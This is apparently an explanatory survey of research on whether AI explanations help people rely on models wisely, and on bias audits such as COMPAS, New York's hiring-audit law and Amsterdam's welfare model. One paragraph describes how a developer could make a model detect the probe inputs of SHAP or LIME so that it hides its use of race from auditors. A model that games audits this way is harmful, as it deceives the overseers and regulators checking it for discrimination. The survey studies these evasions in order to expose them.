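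Even if explanations do raise trust, people may not rely on a system more wisely. Suppose a model gives loan officers 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. With invented figures, two explanations might have these effects:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 80 |
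| Informative explanation | 56 of 70 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 62 |

With the persuasive explanation, the officers accept 20 more recommendations and would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The informative explanation makes them much better at this but raises total acceptance by only two, so a study that measured only trust or total acceptance could easily miss the benefit. To detect it, an experiment has to count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

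### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Like exaggerated confidence, a persuasive explanation can improve decisions if the AI is much better than the people it advises. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. People alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but they also made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

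Zhang and colleagues chose a task on which people and the AI were closer in accuracy. Participants saw eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned over $50,000. On their own they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. After making a prediction, they saw the AI's prediction and chose between the two. In the first experiment, with 72 people, showing the AI's confidence made them switch to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. In the second, people saw a bar chart of Shapley values, and they switched about equally often whether the AI was confident or not.

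Only nine people saw the bar chart, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Neither the confidence figures nor the chart made the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the confidence figures did not help because the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people, who had no better answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, much like the persuasive explanation in the table.

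Showing people a simple model instead of explaining a complex one does not guarantee that they will rely on it more appropriately either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) separates three things that a readable model might change: whether people can predict its output, how closely they follow it, and whether they notice its errors. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Zhang and colleagues report that in several earlier experiments, transparency had little effect on people's willingness to trust a model. In some of them, the extra information may have overloaded people and made their decisions worse.

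### Explaining doubt instead of the verdict

Most explanations give reasons for the model's answer, so it is unsurprising that they persuade people. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead tested explanations of why the model's certainty is high or low, for example because two documents conflict. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the level of certainty, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

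| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points | 83% |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but neither kind reliably changed how often they used right or wrong verdicts. This is probably because people without an explanation opened more of the documents, and could find out from them what an explanation would have said. The study therefore cannot show how explanations affect people who have nothing else to consult, such as a loan officer who sees only a score and a list of reasons.

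People who reported more trust in the AI used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the source documents less (−0.29).

The explanations of certainty could also be hard to follow. In one case, the claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as was used to build it. A document's headline denied that a professor had said this. The explanation cited the headline as evidence against the claim, then cited a fragment of the same headline as evidence for it. One participant called some of the AI's explanations "very contradictory".

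### Biased models and medical images

Doctors know more about their task than most participants in these experiments, so they might be better at using an explanation to catch an error. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions, test results and chest X-rays for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each a cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half also saw image explanations.

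| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. With explanations, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate on the biased model's cases, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval includes benefits large enough to undo more than half of the harm, but not all of it.

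According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations therefore did not hide the model's real reasons, but to avoid being misled, clinicians would have had to notice the highlighted bone, realize that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discount the prediction.

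*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations for medical images, rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Another study was only a survey, in which 97 clinicians rated a similar kind of explanation highly for trust and clarity.

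### Telling users about a model's limits

If people overlook warnings in an explanation, designers could describe the model's weaknesses beforehand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who were not medical experts. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a score for melanoma risk, a score for its similarity to the model's training data, and a heat map of the pixels that mattered. Before seeing the images, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's output for the same lesion. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

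People who saw the warning rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples. But the warning had no reliable effect on their answers to a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, after the researchers controlled for differences such as people's general inclination to trust AI. Ratings also did not come closer to the model's actual performance over the 15 cases, but participants got no feedback on which predictions were right.

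Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases mattered far more than the introduction. They measured how far people's trust in individual predictions was from the model's performance. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added about 3%. They infer that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the sets explained only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. If everyone had given every set a rating of 70%, the distance from the true accuracy would still have varied between sets. Much of the 31% could therefore arise even if no one noticed how good the predictions were.

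This experiment measured trust rather than reliance, since participants made no diagnoses. Everyone saw the same heat maps, so the experiment cannot show what effect the maps had. The results suggest that a general warning is a weak substitute for being able to check individual predictions.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort when deciding whether to rely on an AI. They can accept its answer, do the task alone or check the answer using the explanation. An explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. They think earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from reading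 an explanation too.

A simple calculation shows what the account implies. Let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, v the value of catching a wrong answer, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as v. Someone who always checks finds an error in a share 1 − a of cases, so checking is better than accepting every answer only if

$$c < (1-a)\,v.$$

Checking must also take less effort than doing the task, or the person would do the task instead.

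Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its path to that exit, either as a highlighted line in the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who checked the path could see the mistake.

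The highlighted path did not reliably reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and people's answers also became more accurate. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it, but a small maze is easy to solve without help. At every maze size, written directions were no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves. When the researchers turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

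In the large mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Under the formula, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents of effort at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would be worth only 1 cent even at the higher rate. So as a system improves, people have less reason to check each answer and become more likely to miss its remaining errors.

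The maze experiments suited explanations because a path through a wall proves that the suggested route is wrong. Most explanations offer no such proof, and a fluent but unfaithful one may hide an error. An explanation therefore has to be easy to check, and the check has to be able to reveal a mistake.

This helps to explain the earlier failures. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the bars added up to the model's score, so participants could in principle have worked out its confidence from them. But they would have had to add up several bars pointing in opposite directions, which is hardly easier than judging the eight facts directly. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could easily look at the highlighted part of an X-ray, but the highlighting could not show whether the patient had pneumonia, so they still had to make the diagnosis themselves.

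The fact-checking experiment also gives the account some support. When documents were available within the task, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways, but ease of access is a plausible reason for the gap. That would be a reason for the bank to show the loan officer the credit-file entry for the old debt, with its date and the lender's name, rather than a score for the debt's importance. The applicant could then settle the matter in minutes with a receipt.

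### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations could fail on one task and help greatly on another. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map.

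| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy further. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), however, AI advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, and explanations did not raise it further.

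In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. People who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those with AI help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on what they saw with its answer. The differences among the groups with AI help were too small to be reliable. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each option instead. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

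The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Another 80 people saw answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% were right.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
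| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which no other group managed. This is the pattern of the informative explanation in the loan example, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. (The paper prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The large difference in accuracy has further support from comparisons between pairs of groups.)

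These results fit the account based on the effort of checking. A logic question is already in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. For a visual puzzle, the reader must match a verbal description to shapes in several panels, which resembles following written directions through a maze. But Cohen and colleagues did not measure effort, and such a reason is easy to find after the fact. The human experts' explanations were also in words but helped much less. People rated the language model's explanations as clearer (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5), which may be part of the reason.

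### Which explanations people believe

At work, people often have to decide whether to use an AI before they see its answer, and then whether to accept that answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both decisions in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models.

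In one part of each game, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team had muted it. Players had no explanation to help them decide whether to mute it, so they relied on its record. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points.

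In the other part, teams gave an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The share of correct answers rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. A team that always picked the better of its two AI answers would have reached 77.6%. Teams rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one (1.7%) or failed to adopt a right one from the AI (3.9%). But when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

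The players seldom cited explanations as their reason for changing an answer (4.4% of decisions). They mostly followed agreement between the AIs (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%). Still, they gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation referred to specific clues in the question.

Gor and colleagues also compared which features of an explanation predicted a correct answer and which predicted the players' choice. The best predictors of correctness were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and had coherent reasoning. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and words shared with the question. Grounding in evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

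One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One of its two AI teammates reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can confirm in seconds that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

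Clues and quotations can make an answer easier to check, but wrong answers can contain them too. Gor and colleagues also did not assign explanations at random, so the agents that cited evidence may have been better at answering, or may have cited it on easier questions. An experiment that added citations to both right and wrong answers could show whether citations help people check an answer or only make it more convincing.

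## Audits for bias and what explanation tools add

A bias audit compares many decisions at once, so it can reveal whether a model rejects more people from one group than from another, even if nobody knows how the model works. A loan officer who reads one explanation at a time cannot see this pattern.

### The choices in an audit

An auditor must decide which groups to compare, which outcome to count, how to measure a difference and which cases to use. Suppose the invented bank wants to compare two groups of customers, A and B. The auditor counts default within two years as the outcome and uses 200 loans from a period when the bank lent to everyone. To keep the arithmetic short, the score has only two values, and the bank plans to refuse anyone with a score of 60%.

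| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored 20%, and their defaults | 60, of whom 12 default | 80, of whom 16 default |
| Applicants scored 60%, and their defaults | 40, of whom 24 default | 20, of whom 12 default |
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate (repayers refused) | 16 of 64 = 25% | 8 of 72 = 11% |
| False negative rate (defaulters approved) | 12 of 36 = 33% | 16 of 28 = 57% |

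The selection-rate ratio is a group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. Here it is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

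The false positive rate is 14 percentage points higher for group A, which disadvantages that group's repayers. The false negative rate is 24 points higher for group B, so the bank would lend to a larger share of that group's defaulters. Calibration within groups shows no gap, because in both groups 20% of people with a score of 20% default, as do 60% of those with a score of 60%. An auditor could therefore pass or fail this score with correct arithmetic, depending on the measure used.

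The number of cases matters as much as the measure. If both groups had a true approval rate of 70% and the auditor saw only ten applicants from each, chance would put the ratio below 0.8 about 45% of the time. With 100 from each, that would happen about 2% of the time. Groups shrink quickly when an auditor looks at combinations such as older Black women. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), shows that fixed thresholds often flag chance differences in such groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test suited to each group's size, which also gives the smallest disparity the data could reveal.

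Free software does most of this arithmetic. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers dozens of measures, along with methods for reducing disparities. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, takes any measure the auditor supplies, calculates it for each group, and reports the largest difference between groups. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, compares each group's error rates with those of a reference group and flags any outside a tolerance the auditor sets.

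The toolkits' summary figures need careful interpretation. For the 200 loans, one measure in AI Fairness 360 takes the difference between groups in how often the bank refuses repayers, and the same difference for defaulters, and averages the two, which gives about 19 points. Fairlearn's nearest equivalent takes the larger difference, 24 points. If a model refused repayers in group A 10 points more often and defaulters there 10 points less often, the average would be zero, although the model would be worse at judging group A. AI Fairness 360 also has a version that averages the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs. No toolkit can determine whether the auditor has picked the right groups, how large a gap is tolerable, or whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters.

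### COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
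|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend: medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended: low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended: medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that such a score meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who had one went on to reoffend. Both calculations are correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When these base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot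 give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same reoffending rate among people scored medium or high.

The economist Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset. This inflated the reoffending rates, and therefore the 63% and 59% figures, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

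A more basic doubt is that the records show arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score calibrated for arrest overstates the risk that a Black defendant will offend. The figures in the table cannot show whether this is happening.

### A health score with the wrong target

With better records, researchers can test the outcome itself. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The study used the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients of a large teaching hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

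The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and it was close to calibrated on cost for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, this was because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients, who had poorer access to care.

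A score can be well calibrated for cost and still understate one group's medical needs. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year in one group and $1,600 in another whose members find it harder to see a doctor. A correct prediction of $8,000 then means four illnesses in the first group and five in the second. An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error in any subgroup, because the bias lies in what the score predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias and tells auditors to check whether the target is a fair stand-in for patients' needs.

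Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if sicker Black patients replaced healthier white patients until the gap in health closed, the share of Black patients in the group that qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract can be misread as giving the share of all Black patients who get help. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then combined predictions of cost and illness, which removed more than 80% of the bias on one measure.

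An explanation tool would probably not have exposed the problem. Race was not an input, and a faithful attribution would have ranked past medical costs near the top, as expected for a model that predicts costs. The researchers found the bias because they had a separate record of how ill the patients were.

### Looking for proxies

Attributions are more useful once an auditor has found a gap and wants to know which inputs produce it. Removing race from a model does not prevent it from using a proxy, an input such as a postcode that carries much of the same information. An auditor can first test how well each input predicts the protected trait, then check how much those inputs contribute to the score. Because SHAP's shares sum to each person's gap from the average score, the gap between two groups' averages splits exactly into a part for each input:

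$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f \mid B]=\sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A]-\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid B]\bigr),$$

where f is the score and φ_i is the share of input i. In the table of 200 loans, the average score is 36% in group A and 28% in group B. Postcode might account for six of those eight points and income for two. The auditor would then retrain the model without postcodes to see how much the gap narrows and how much accuracy the bank loses.

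The effects of different features can also cancel out, leaving no gap in average scores. Suppose that postcode adds five points to every score in group A and subtracts five in group B, while income does the reverse. The scores are then the same in both groups, and so are the approval rates. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for such cases that compares explanations between groups instead of outputs. The auditor computes the Shapley values for each person and trains a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict the person's group from those values alone. Its predictions would all be correct in this example, and any accuracy better than chance on new cases means that features contribute differently to the scores of the two groups.

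This standard is demanding because if members of group A earn less, the shares for income will reveal their group, even in a model that uses only income. The bank and its regulator would still have to decide whether income is a legitimate reason. Another of Ferrara's methods, CONDOR, addresses that question more directly and needs no access to the model's internals. It removes from both the ranking and the protected trait whatever the legitimate inputs can explain, then tests whether the remainders are still related. Someone still has to list the legitimate inputs, and one of them may itself carry the effects of past discrimination.

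Proxy detection is also where unstable attributions do the most harm, because a proxy is by definition correlated with something else. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. If one of these inputs were a postcode, an auditor might report a proxy in March and clear the model in April, after a routine update that changed almost no decisions. Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxies are "provably unreliable" under collinearity, which is too broad, because not every correlated pair changes order and a finding about one model may be correct for that model. But the instability is a good reason not to treat one model's ranking as evidence about a lender's general practice.

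Their check is simple enough to run before reporting a finding. The auditor trains M models that differ only in their random seed, records the difference in average share between the two inputs in each, and computes

$$Z=\frac{|\text{mean difference}|}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{M}}.$$

If the differences in five models are 4, −3, 2, −5 and 1 points, Z is about 0.1, far below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the order of the two inputs is unreliable. The gap in approval rates usually varies much less, because the retrained models make similar predictions. It is therefore safer for an auditor to report the gap first and present the suspected proxy as a lead to follow up.

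Explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME don't protect against a developer who wants to deceive. The developer can train a model to detect the artificial cases these tools run it on and ignore race in those cases, while still using race for real applicants. Comparing actual decisions between racial groups would still show the difference in outcomes.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit for certain automated tools used in hiring or promotion. Employers must post a summary on their websites and notify candidates. The summary gives the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, along with each rate's ratio to the highest rate. For tools that produce scores, it gives the share of each group above the median score instead. It also includes the number of people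 the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require employers to report error rates or calibration, which can't be measured without knowing how well rejected candidates would have done the job. The median can also be misleading, because if an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, a group might have half its members above the median and nobody among the interviewees.

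Few employers have published audit reports. In a study led by Lucas Wright, students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because it does not cover every hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, and Wright and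 colleagues call the resulting lack of disclosure "null compliance".

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Some may not reflect bias, because an audit that compares a dozen or more groups will often contain a low ratio by chance, especially if some groups are small.

Missing data is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 = 27% to 90/150 = 60%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they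 acknowledge. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the tool in use. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell whether the employer that posted an audit had contributed any. The law also allows test data when there are too few real cases, and one audit used randomly generated scores. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

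Enforcement was also weak. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law over its first two years "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

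The department has since become more assertive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. It says algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

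The federal rules behind Local Law 144's measures may be withdrawn. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has proposed to rescind. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In July the EEOC also proposed to end the report from which the law takes its race and sex categories. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers would remain liable for unjustified disparities, because that liability comes from a statute and Supreme Court precedent. For auditors, the danger is that employers who no longer have to report their workers'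 race and sex may take less care to record them for applicants.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam went much further than New York's law requires. The city wanted its Smart Check model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists obtained the code and had the city run their tests on real records, which the city could not share under data-protection law. The contribution of each of the model's 15 inputs was visible, and none of the inputs was gender, nationality or ethnic background.

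The original model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but which group it wronged depended on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

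The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Under this measure, blameless applicants in one group can still be flagged more often than those in the other. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants gave no cause for investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch applicants.

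Staff tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the opposite among cases that did not deserve investigation. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, grew.

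From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Now Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The city shelved it that November.

Part of the failure was poor calibration. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Suppose the model was calibrated on data in which half the cases had that label, and 7% of real applications deserved investigation. An application that scored 0.56, the city's cutoff, would then have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of needless investigations, as Lighthouse Reports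 notes, but it would not obviously have removed the new bias.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed between the test and the pilot, or the reweighting may have fitted peculiarities of the old cases. The reversal may also have been due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the differences between groups. The labels came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. Because the model replaced the staff's screening during the pilot, the city could no longer compare the model with the staff. That comparison would have mattered because the staff had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

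The readable design did not prevent any of this. The city and the journalists could see what information the model used, but they had to count its errors to learn how it treated each group, and the results changed from one year to the next.

### Whether a published audit raises trust

There is little direct evidence, and it concerns labels rather than tables of ratios. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a label made them more willing to trust and use an AI system, particularly when the stakes were high. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally had no effect on trust and raised it only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Neither result shows that people can tell whether an audit is sound, so a seal from an auditor that never fails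 anyone could raise trust just as much.

Most job applicants in New York have probably never seen an audit, given that six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports. An applicant who did find one would often be wrong to be reassured by it, because it might cover other employers' candidates or leave out most of the people the tool had scored.

Amsterdam's audit was serious but still gave residents the wrong impression. Before the pilot had produced results, the city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The statement was based on real tests, so a resident who believed it would have had good reason to trust the model. The resident would have learned that the statement was out of date only if the city also published the pilot's results.

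## Records of systems in use

Few operators publish as much about a failed system as Amsterdam did. For most other systems, the evidence comes from hospital data, regulators' reports and court decisions. These records document faults far more often than a loss of trust. Either can occur without the other, because people may keep using a model that works badly or stop trusting one that works as its owner intended.

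### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

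One evaluation of a sepsis prediction model covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of those without one. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group a warning could help most.

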